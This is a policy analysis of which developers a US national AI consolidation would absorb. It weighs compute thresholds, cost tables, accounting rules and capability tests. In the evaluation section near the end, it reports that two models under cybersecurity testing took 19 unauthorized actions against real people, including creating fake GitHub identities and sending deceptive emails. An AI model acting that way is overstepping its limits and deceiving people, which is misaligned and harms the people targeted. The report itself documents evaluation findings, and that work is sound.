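# Which AI developers would a national consolidation have to absorb?

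## What would a national AI consolidation take over, and why does it need a boundary?

Under a national consolidation of artificial intelligence (AI), a government brings its country's most advanced AI development into one project that it owns or directs, and closes that work to everyone else. The United States has not adopted such a policy, though senators, a president and several policy writers have suggested versions or parts of one. Any version needs a rule for which developers must join, which must stop and which may carry on. A covered developer is one that the government would absorb or shut down under that rule. Lawmakers and policy writers base such rules on the amount of computing that went into a model, what the model can do, or facts about the organization, such as its revenue or line of business.

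If the US government merged OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI smoothly, it would still have to decide whether to absorb Nvidia, which designs chips that AI labs train on and also trains its own language models. It would face the same decision about a robotics company that trains large networks to turn camera images into arm movements, and about a university where a research group trains a language model on a shared computing cluster. Newspapers don't usually call these organizations AI labs, but they all use similar chips and mathematics and hire from the same small pool of people. Absorbing Nvidia would put the government in charge of a supplier to the whole industry and a business in graphics cards for games, but excluding it would leave a skilled training team outside the merger with first claim on the hardware.

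### How a model comes about

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the network predicts a piece of data, such as the next word of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats across trillions of words. Further training, on worked examples and on tasks whose answers a computer can check, turns the network into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long jobs by itself.

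All this takes chips, data and experienced staff. Data centers house the chips by the tens of thousands, and many of these centers belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers and rent computing to others. The developer ends up with a file containing the model's weights. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a critique from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that the weights can represent billions of dollars of investment and still fit on a thumb drive. The developer can keep the file and sell access to the model over the internet, reserve the model for its own use, or publish the weights. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone with the hardware can run and modify it.

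The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic on a chip. For a standard network in which every parameter takes part in every step, the total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to do this, and 100,000 such chips would take about a month.

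A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label even if its weights don't change.

It is also not always clear who the developer is. One company may own the data center, another may run the training, and a third may take published weights and train them further for drug discovery. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing program. It defines a developer broadly, as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce that was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

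### Whom to buy, whom to direct, whom to stop

A government could consolidate by ownership, buying the companies or taking their shares. Officials would then have to choose which legal entities to acquire, and would get everything inside each one. That is fairly simple for a company that does little except develop models. But Google DeepMind belongs to a group that also runs a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud, so the government would have to separate the lab from the group to own it without those businesses. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law among the questions that a direct takeover would raise, and describes them as unlikely to be resolved quickly.

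The Defense Production Act of 1950 may let the government consolidate AI development without buying the developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the executive could compel companies to accept contracts that the national defense requires. The executive could also use its authority over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to direct computing power to the government's project. Private development would remain legal, but too little computing power would be left for anyone else to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that whether this is feasible is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

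Under this form, officials decide whom to direct, and the most important firms are those that own computing hardware, whether or not they train models. This approach is imprecise because a chip shortage would harm a robotics company or a university as much as a rival lab, though no official decided that the company or the university should stop.

Congress could also give one project the exclusive right to develop frontier AI. The government would then have to define what is forbidden to everyone else precisely enough that people can tell in advance whether a planned training run is illegal. A short list of named companies could be enough for a purchase, but a ban must also cover companies that don't exist yet, such as one founded by engineers who leave the project.

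A real consolidation would probably mix these forms, and the lists need not match. Nvidia might only have to give the project's orders priority. The university's only involvement might be obeying the ban.

### Two kinds of error

Wrongful inclusion means absorbing or stopping a developer whose work does not serve the consolidation's purpose. Wrongful exclusion means leaving out a developer that can do the work the consolidation exists to contain.

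Any law with a threshold will cover some firms by mistake and miss others, but under a reporting law these errors mostly do little harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, has "transparency" and "reporting" in its full name, and a firm covered by such a law by mistake files unnecessary reports. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes further: a covered developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, could not deploy its system without complying, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The firm would still keep its staff and owners, while a firm that a consolidation covers by mistake may lose both.

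A definition that works well for a reporting law can be much too wide for absorption, because wrongly absorbing a developer does more harm than wrongly requiring it to report. Let p be the probability that a developer can do the work in question, I the harm of including it wrongly, and E the harm of excluding it wrongly. Covering the developer makes sense when (1 − p) × I is smaller than p × E, or equivalently when p is greater than I / (I + E). Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 100. If I is 1, roughly the position under a reporting law, the government should cover any developer with more than about a 1 percent chance of being able to do the work. If I is 50, as it might be for absorption, the cut-off rises to about 33 percent.

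Wrongly excluding a developer also does more harm in a consolidation than under a reporting rule, which is a reason to draw the boundary more widely. Under a reporting rule, the government is only missing a report. A capable developer left out of a consolidation becomes the one private place where people can still do frontier work, and it can hire people who would rather not work for the government.

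Mistakes in defining what is covered are also harder to undo in a consolidation than in a testing program. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, which would take effect once Congress approved it by joint resolution. That process is slow but workable for a testing program. In a consolidation, correcting the definition would not restore a company that had already lost its engineers and customers.

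### The purpose decides who belongs inside

Both definitions of error lean on the purpose of the consolidation, and people who favor consolidation want different things from it.

One aim of consolidation is to reduce racing between developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having one project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work) with having several. Competing projects have a reason to move fast and neglect safety. Merging them removes much of that pressure, though Hadshar and Davidson add that regulation might also reduce it and that firms sometimes compete to be safer. The merger has to be nearly complete to end the race, because even one strong lab left outside would compete with the government project. Universities and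 robotics companies can stay out unless they can build general-purpose models near the frontier. A "Western" project could also include developers outside the United States, such as a company in Paris, which Congress has no power to merge.

If the aim is to keep rivals from stealing weights, the project has to take in or guard every place that holds weights worth stealing, including hyperscalers' data centers. Hadshar and Davidson observe that a single project has fewer security systems to defend, but that part of the attack surface grows with the number of people and buildings, so a large enough project could be easier to steal from than several small ones. Absorbing a robotics company with thousands of staff would add people and buildings, but perhaps no secrets that an adversary wants. Once an open-weight developer has released its weights, there is nothing left to steal, so only halting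 publication would help.

A consolidation meant to share the wealth from AI would need a different list, based on profit and market value. A chipmaker would belong on it even if it had never trained a model. A technically strong lab without revenue could be added later, and a university would not be included.

A government that wants a military lead has the strongest reason to take over a wide range of companies. The robotics company now looks useful too, because armies want mobile machines. Hadshar and Davidson consider the case in which the United States pools all Western computing to speed up its own development, which would bring in the hyperscalers. But they think China might speed up in response, and that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project.

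They tentatively conclude that centralizing is probably a net harm because it concentrates power, though they call this very uncertain. This complicates the argument from racing. Each capable developer the project absorbs leaves one fewer outsider with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and absorbing all of them to end the race would leave none. One safeguard they suggest is to let many companies fine-tune the project's models (train them a little further) and compete to sell access. Those companies would have to be legal and remain outside the project, but a ban that borrowed the Hawley–Blumenthal phrase "substantially modifies" could apply to them.

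Writers on consolidation have given much less thought to which developers a project should include than to what happens inside it. Hadshar and Davidson mostly treat "projects" as ready-made units and ask how many there should be. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes centralization and recommends seven safety features, among them a board with binding authority, protocols for pausing, and a body to track foreign progress. None of the seven is a rule for deciding which laboratories the project takes over. Drafters of testing and reporting bills have done more work on definitions, but errors in those definitions would do less harm.

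### The American debate in late 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did much to bring state control of AI into public view. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic refused the department's terms on February 26, 2026. On March 3, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from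 the court's opinion.

The courts have split. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a judge in Northern California called the government's action "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different law. A designation is an official decision about a named developer or model, and it needs no numerical threshold. The upheld designation pushed Anthropic out of the military's supply chain, which is the opposite of absorbing it, but it shows that officials singled out one company by name and won at least once in court. The government's later dispute with Anthropic, over its Mythos and Fable models, was about what the models could do.

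Talk of public ownership has mostly concerned shares. In July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a stake of that size. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). President Trump has talked of voluntary stakes, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on top AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* compares the two plans and calculates that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Which companies these plans would cover depends on what "leading" and "top" mean, and Sanders's bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, has to turn such a word into a legal test.

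Members of Congress have proposed studying nationalization. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The Cairo Review quotes the same wording from a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and treats it as an early sign of contingency planning. FAI attacks the draft for directing the department to study the nationalization of AI labs. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the testing program but does not mention nationalization.

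Outside Congress the positions are blunter. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both full government ownership and equity stakes. He argues, among other things, that once the state is a co-owner, officials must decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to the nuclear analogy that many of these plans rest on. The administration has named four leaders for its "Super Intelligence Force," but the force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in October in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

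Many observers expect that full consolidation will never happen. They expect "soft nationalization" instead, in which the government gains control step by step while the companies stay privately owned. In the sequence the Cairo Review describes, the government first gains visibility through reporting and testing, then sets conditions on training and release, and then integrates the labs through classified work and government priority over computing. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if all that fails, or after a crisis. An executive order of June 2026 fits the early part of this sequence, since it rejects licensing and offers "covered frontier labs" a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access before release. The practical case for soft nationalization is strong, because some of the leading labs are tightly integrated into companies worth more than a trillion dollars,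 and contracts and rules could give the government most of what it wants at far lower cost.

If that forecast holds, the government can manage without a single boundary for a long time, because each lever can have its own list of developers. But a president who turned to consolidation in an emergency would have little time to write a new definition, and the ones available would be those that officials had already drawn up for testing and reporting.

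## Can training compute mark the boundary?

Most of the definitions already available to officials contain a compute test, a rule that covers a developer if it trained a model using more than a set amount of compute, and they set that amount at 10^26 FLOP. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses this threshold. So do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and a bipartisan House draft, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, though California reserves its strictest rules for developers with large revenues.

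Lawmakers have good reasons to like training compute as a measure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that training a large model requires a lot of computing, and that the amount can be measured objectively and tends to rise with performance. A developer can also estimate the amount before training starts, because engineers have to choose the model size, the quantity of data and the number of chips in advance. During the run, the developer can track the running total in its logs. A ban on private frontier training would depend on the advance estimate.

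Training compute can also be traced to physical hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Officials could find most of the places where a very large training run could happen by using records from a few owners.

But *The role of compute thresholds* recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A government that absorbed every developer above a threshold without further inquiry would be relying on it much more heavily than its defenders recommend.

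### Working out the number

The quickest way to estimate training compute is with a formula: FLOP is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

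Suppose the developer then uses 20 percent more compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to favor whatever led to success. This raises the total to 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A law would cover this developer only if it counted both the initial training and the reinforcement learning.

In a mixture-of-experts network, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula uses the number of active parameters instead of the total. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token, therefore counts the same as the model above.

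The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an official example of each method. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The hardware method gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The smaller model took almost nine times as much compute, so parameter count is a poor substitute for training compute.

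Developers already estimate training compute for compliance. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for "sovereign AI", estimates that its larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on roughly 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. Even if every chip had run at peak speed throughout, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. When a developer is that far below a threshold, no reasonable dispute about method can change which side it falls on.

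### What each line costs to reach

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the run's cost at around $500 million, or about one dollar per 10^18 FLOP.

Rental prices give a similar answer. At the speed recorded for Thomson, one B200 does about 5.2 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. The table uses an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, although real prices vary severalfold with the provider and contract.

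| Threshold | B200 hours | Rent at $4 an hour | Cost at Grok 4's rate | B200s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 190,000 | $0.8 million | $1 million | 90 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 million | $8 million | $10 million | 890 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 19 million | $77 million | $100 million | 8,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 190 million | $770 million | $1 billion | 89,000 |

Thomson's chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak speed, which is high. At 30 percent the rental figures would roughly double.

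A well-funded university group or a small startup could pay for a $1 million training run. A $10 million run requires a venture-backed company or a big firm with a side interest in AI. A $100 million run requires a developer with a serious AI business or a very rich parent company. Only the largest technology companies, and the few labs that investors fund on the same scale, could pay for a $1 billion run.

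These costs cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments and other research, not to final runs. The table therefore shows roughly what a run costs a developer that already knows how to train the model, which is the relevant cost for engineers who leave a nationalized lab and start again elsewhere.

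People who want to prohibit large training runs disagree about where on this scale the ban should begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would forbid training above a set amount of compute, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit would ban a $1 million project, while the highest would permit one costing $900 million.

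### Who would be over the line

Epoch AI's list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries from twelve developers. Seven are American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. Three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the others are Mistral in France and Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American developers account for 26 of the 33 models. A chart by Poleg, drawn from Epoch's database and updated in August 2026, shows a similar pattern in total compute, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all estimated frontier training compute.

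A 10^25 line would thus have brought Nvidia into an American consolidation because of its language model Nemotron-4 340B. Only two models on the list have numerical estimates of 10^26 or more, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch labels the second figure speculative. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. An official working from public evidence in mid-2025 could have shown that xAI was over a 10^26 line and argued that Anthropic was, but could not have proved it for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

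Training compute is hard to use as a boundary partly because developers seldom publish it. When they don't, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases. Epoch labels the estimates in its wider database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

Epoch AI's published figures can place OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on either side of the American line. Epoch's list puts the model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the line. But its cost estimate for the model was based on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, even the low ends of both ranges give about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the line.

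A developer knows its total training compute and a government can demand the logs, but officials would have to trust them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that reported compute is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed all its runs. That is tolerable for a reporting law, but a company has a much stronger motive to understate its total if the figure determines whether it stays independent.

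Forecasters expect the number of models above any fixed compute threshold to grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030.

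These forecasts are hard to check. Epoch's count of 33 models by mid-2025 is compatible with Kumar and Manning's range for 10^25, since reaching its lower end would take about 20 more models a year. Too little information is public to judge the forecast for 10^26. Epoch's 2026 summary of key figures still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, even though it also puts growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. Most likely, developers have done larger runs without publishing the totals. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a commentator's analysis, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but that is one person's inference.

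Counting models also overstates how many companies a consolidation would have to absorb, because one company can train several models. Epoch's list averages 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio held, 30 models above 10^26 would mean about 11 developers worldwide, and the Kumar and Manning range for 2028 would mean 16 to 54. The true numbers are probably lower, since the established labs keep releasing new models. A government could negotiate with 11 companies, but absorbing 54 would be more like nationalizing an industry.

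### What "or" and "and" do

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order described "dual-use foundation models" by their breadth and potential dangers, and told the Department of Commerce to set and update the technical conditions for its reporting rules. Until Commerce did so, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time. President Trump revoked the order, but the 10^26 placeholder had already spread.

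*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how California's Senate Bill 1047 borrowed the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 and combined it with a second test. The state senate's May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* enough computing that the model could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model above that threshold on common benchmarks. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test. The final text covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations *and* the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

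The change of conjunction reversed the effect of the extra clause. Three invented models show how.

| Model | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, cost $200 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on cheap chips, cost $60 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 FLOP, cost $10 million, as good as a 2024 model above 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

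A second condition joined by "or" can only add models, which reduces wrongful exclusion but increases wrongful inclusion, while one joined by "and" can only remove them. The assembly's change had no immediate effect, because any run above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. That no longer reliably holds. At Grok 4's rate, $100 million buys almost exactly 10^26 operations, and an efficient developer renting B200s at $4 an hour could pass 10^26 for about $77 million and fall outside the rule. As computing gets cheaper, the dollar floor becomes the effective threshold, so halving the price would raise that threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations.

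Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure in the final version, but changing the $100 million would have required a new statute. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor and a clause on distilled models (those trained on a stronger model's outputs), but amendments in March 2026 removed both.

The final SB 1047 also covered developers that fine-tuned a covered model, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that much computing costs about $30 million, so nearly every business that adapts a model for a particular trade would have been exempt. If a consolidation were designed to let many companies fine-tune and resell the government project's models, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, it could use this rule almost unchanged.

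### What counts as training

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually count only the final run of initial training, according to *The role of compute thresholds*. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could have a training total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP or almost six times that, depending on what the law counts. In an invented history, its initial training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning took another 1.8 × 10^24. The developer also used 3 × 10^24 on an earlier run that it abandoned. A larger "teacher" model with 400 billion active parameters wrote 2 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which adds 1.6 × 10^24 at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 1.54 × 10^25. If the law also counts the teacher's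 own training, on 15 trillion tokens, that adds 3.6 × 10^25 and brings the total to about 5.1 × 10^25.

Each of these choices can greatly change the computing total. Epoch AI estimates that initial training once took about 100 times as much computing as everything afterwards. It cites an estimate that developers then became able to increase computing for the later stage tenfold every four months. At that rate, the later stage would grow from 1 percent of initial training to the same size in eight months, though Epoch doubts that such growth can last long. The usual formula is also a poor guide to reinforcement learning, because generating an attempt takes computing even if the developer discards it.

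*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is the fullest attempt to settle these disputes. Its starting rule is to count everything a developer spends on computing to make a model, including teacher models and discarded branches. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, instead recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out abandoned branches. The paper's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop directly. That figure left out R1, the stronger model whose outputs had improved V3. Because R1 was itself built on V3, Epoch AI counts the two as a single model. A rule that includes teacher models therefore has to avoid counting the same run twice.

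The count-everything rule has exceptions. Developers may leave out the computing behind open resources they got for free, such as a published model, unless they recently released the resource themselves (the suggested period is six months). They may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the data, so that caution doesn't count against them. They may use reasonable estimates if they explain them in an itemized report that auditors can check. Casper and colleagues also want officials to revisit the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

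They recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which is enough by itself, whereas the final SB 1047 required both. Their reason is that a developer can trade one against the other, for example by using text written by people, which is expensive but uses no computing, instead of text written by machines, which is cheap but uses a great deal.

For a consolidation, the rule that counts all training compute looks right, because the government wants to know who has the skill to train models, and abandoned runs build that skill too. The exemption for safety work is sound in principle but hard to enforce, because an official would have to decide case by case whether a safety experiment had also improved the model.

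The exemption for open resources leaves a larger gap. A company could download a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, train it further with 10^24 FLOP, and report only the 10^24. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite SB 1047's fine-tuning rule as one possible solution.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. But developers can substitute one for the other. In the paper's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length or samples many answers.

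Adding inference to the total would not solve this, because the rule would then pick out popular models. Each token from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so a service that produced 10 trillion tokens a day would pass 10^26 in 50 days without the model getting any better. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained further to benefit from long reasoning. That might work for a reporting law, but in a consolidation it would put the boundary at about $1 million, which a university group could afford.

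### Strong models from small runs

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024, is the standard example of a strong model that a compute test would probably miss. Epoch AI judges from the model's small size that training it took less than 10^25 FLOP, and says the same of its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini.

OpenAI's flagship GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch attributes this to new reasoning techniques, which it says let developers cut initial training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its rough illustration, spending $20 million on initial training and $2 million on later training could match the performance of a model that had $200 million of initial training and $2 million of later training. Epoch also found that most of the best models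 in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. By its estimate for GPT-4, that is less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^26 FLOP line would have missed most of the leading models of the period.

More compute did not reliably produce a better model, either. Grok 4 had more initial training data than any model before it, but evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

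Epoch expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 fits that expectation, so the biggest labs' training runs may well exceed every American threshold again.

o1-mini is a weaker objection when the test applies to developers rather than individual models, as it would in a consolidation. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^25 threshold would have covered the company and everything it made. The test works less well for a developer that has done no large training run. DeepSeek, for example, does not appear on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, despite the attention its models received. The test would wrongly exclude an American company in the same position, with a capable team and a method that needed little compute.

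### Moving the line

*The role of compute thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, or about $6 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. The performance clause in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would therefore have covered cheaper models, further from the frontier, as time passed.

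California's current law, SB 53, requires officials to reassess its definition every year but doesn't dictate the result, so they could raise or lower the compute threshold. A government worried about a fixed danger, such as help with building weapons, would have to lower a 10^26 threshold to about 1.6 × 10^25 after two years to keep covering the same level of ability. One that wants to end a race among the leaders would have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27, almost 160 times the lower figure, to keep pace with the largest runs, which grow about fivefold a year on Epoch's trend.

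Kumar and Manning tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a far steadier count than any fixed threshold gives. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

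Both methods become harder to use after a consolidation, because the largest training run will then belong to the government and may be secret. If the government project trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, a factor-of-ten rule would allow private companies to use up to 10^27 FLOP, and publishing that limit would reveal the approximate size of the project's run. Annual changes also suit a ban better than a purchase, since officials can raise the limit on new training runs each year but cannot easily undo the previous year's takeovers.

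## Can model capability mark the boundary?

A capability test covers any developer whose model can do specified things, such as break into well-defended computer systems. Officials can measure this with evaluations, in which a model attempts set tasks under controlled conditions, or leave the decision to an official body. Either way, the test is based on the capability the government fears or wants, which training compute indicates only roughly. A good capability test would cover a ten-person company that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, but not a robotics company that had spent heavily on chips to train robots to fold laundry.

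*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that better algorithms gradually weaken a fixed compute threshold but don't affect a capability test. A model that can shut down a power grid is dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. California's senators sought the same advantage in May 2024, when their version of SB 1047 covered models of equivalent performance. Absorbing a developer makes sense only if it is fairly likely to be able to do the work, so direct evidence of what its model can do ought to prevent a consolidation from absorbing developers that can't do the work or missing ones that can.

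### Choosing abilities, tests and a pass mark

Someone first has to decide which abilities count. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave three examples in its broad definition of a dual-use foundation model: making it much easier for non-experts to create or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Developers also watch for automated AI research, in which models build their successors. Anthropic saw signs in August 2026 that its models were getting better at this, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

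A government worried about weapons would test whether models help with hacking and biology. One that wants to end a race between labs would care most about automated AI research, because a lab whose models speed up its own work can pull ahead of the others. A government that mainly wants to share the wealth from AI would have little use for a capability test, since benchmarks don't measure profit.

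Then someone has to choose the evaluations. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off key safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. That is the right set-up for measuring what a model can do, rather than what its customers can get it to do. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

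Whether a model passes a capability test depends partly on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If a model breaks into a test system in 5 percent of its attempts (an invented figure), an evaluator who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while one who allows 50 has about a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). Real attackers can usually try again, so the second figure better reflects the danger.

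Luck also affects which models near the line are covered. If the law covers any model that solves at least 25 of 50 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 45 percent has about a 28 percent chance of being covered, and one with a true rate of 55 percent has about a 20 percent chance of escaping coverage. Raising the test to 250 of 500 tasks cuts the 45 percent model's chance of being covered to about 1 percent, but hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write.

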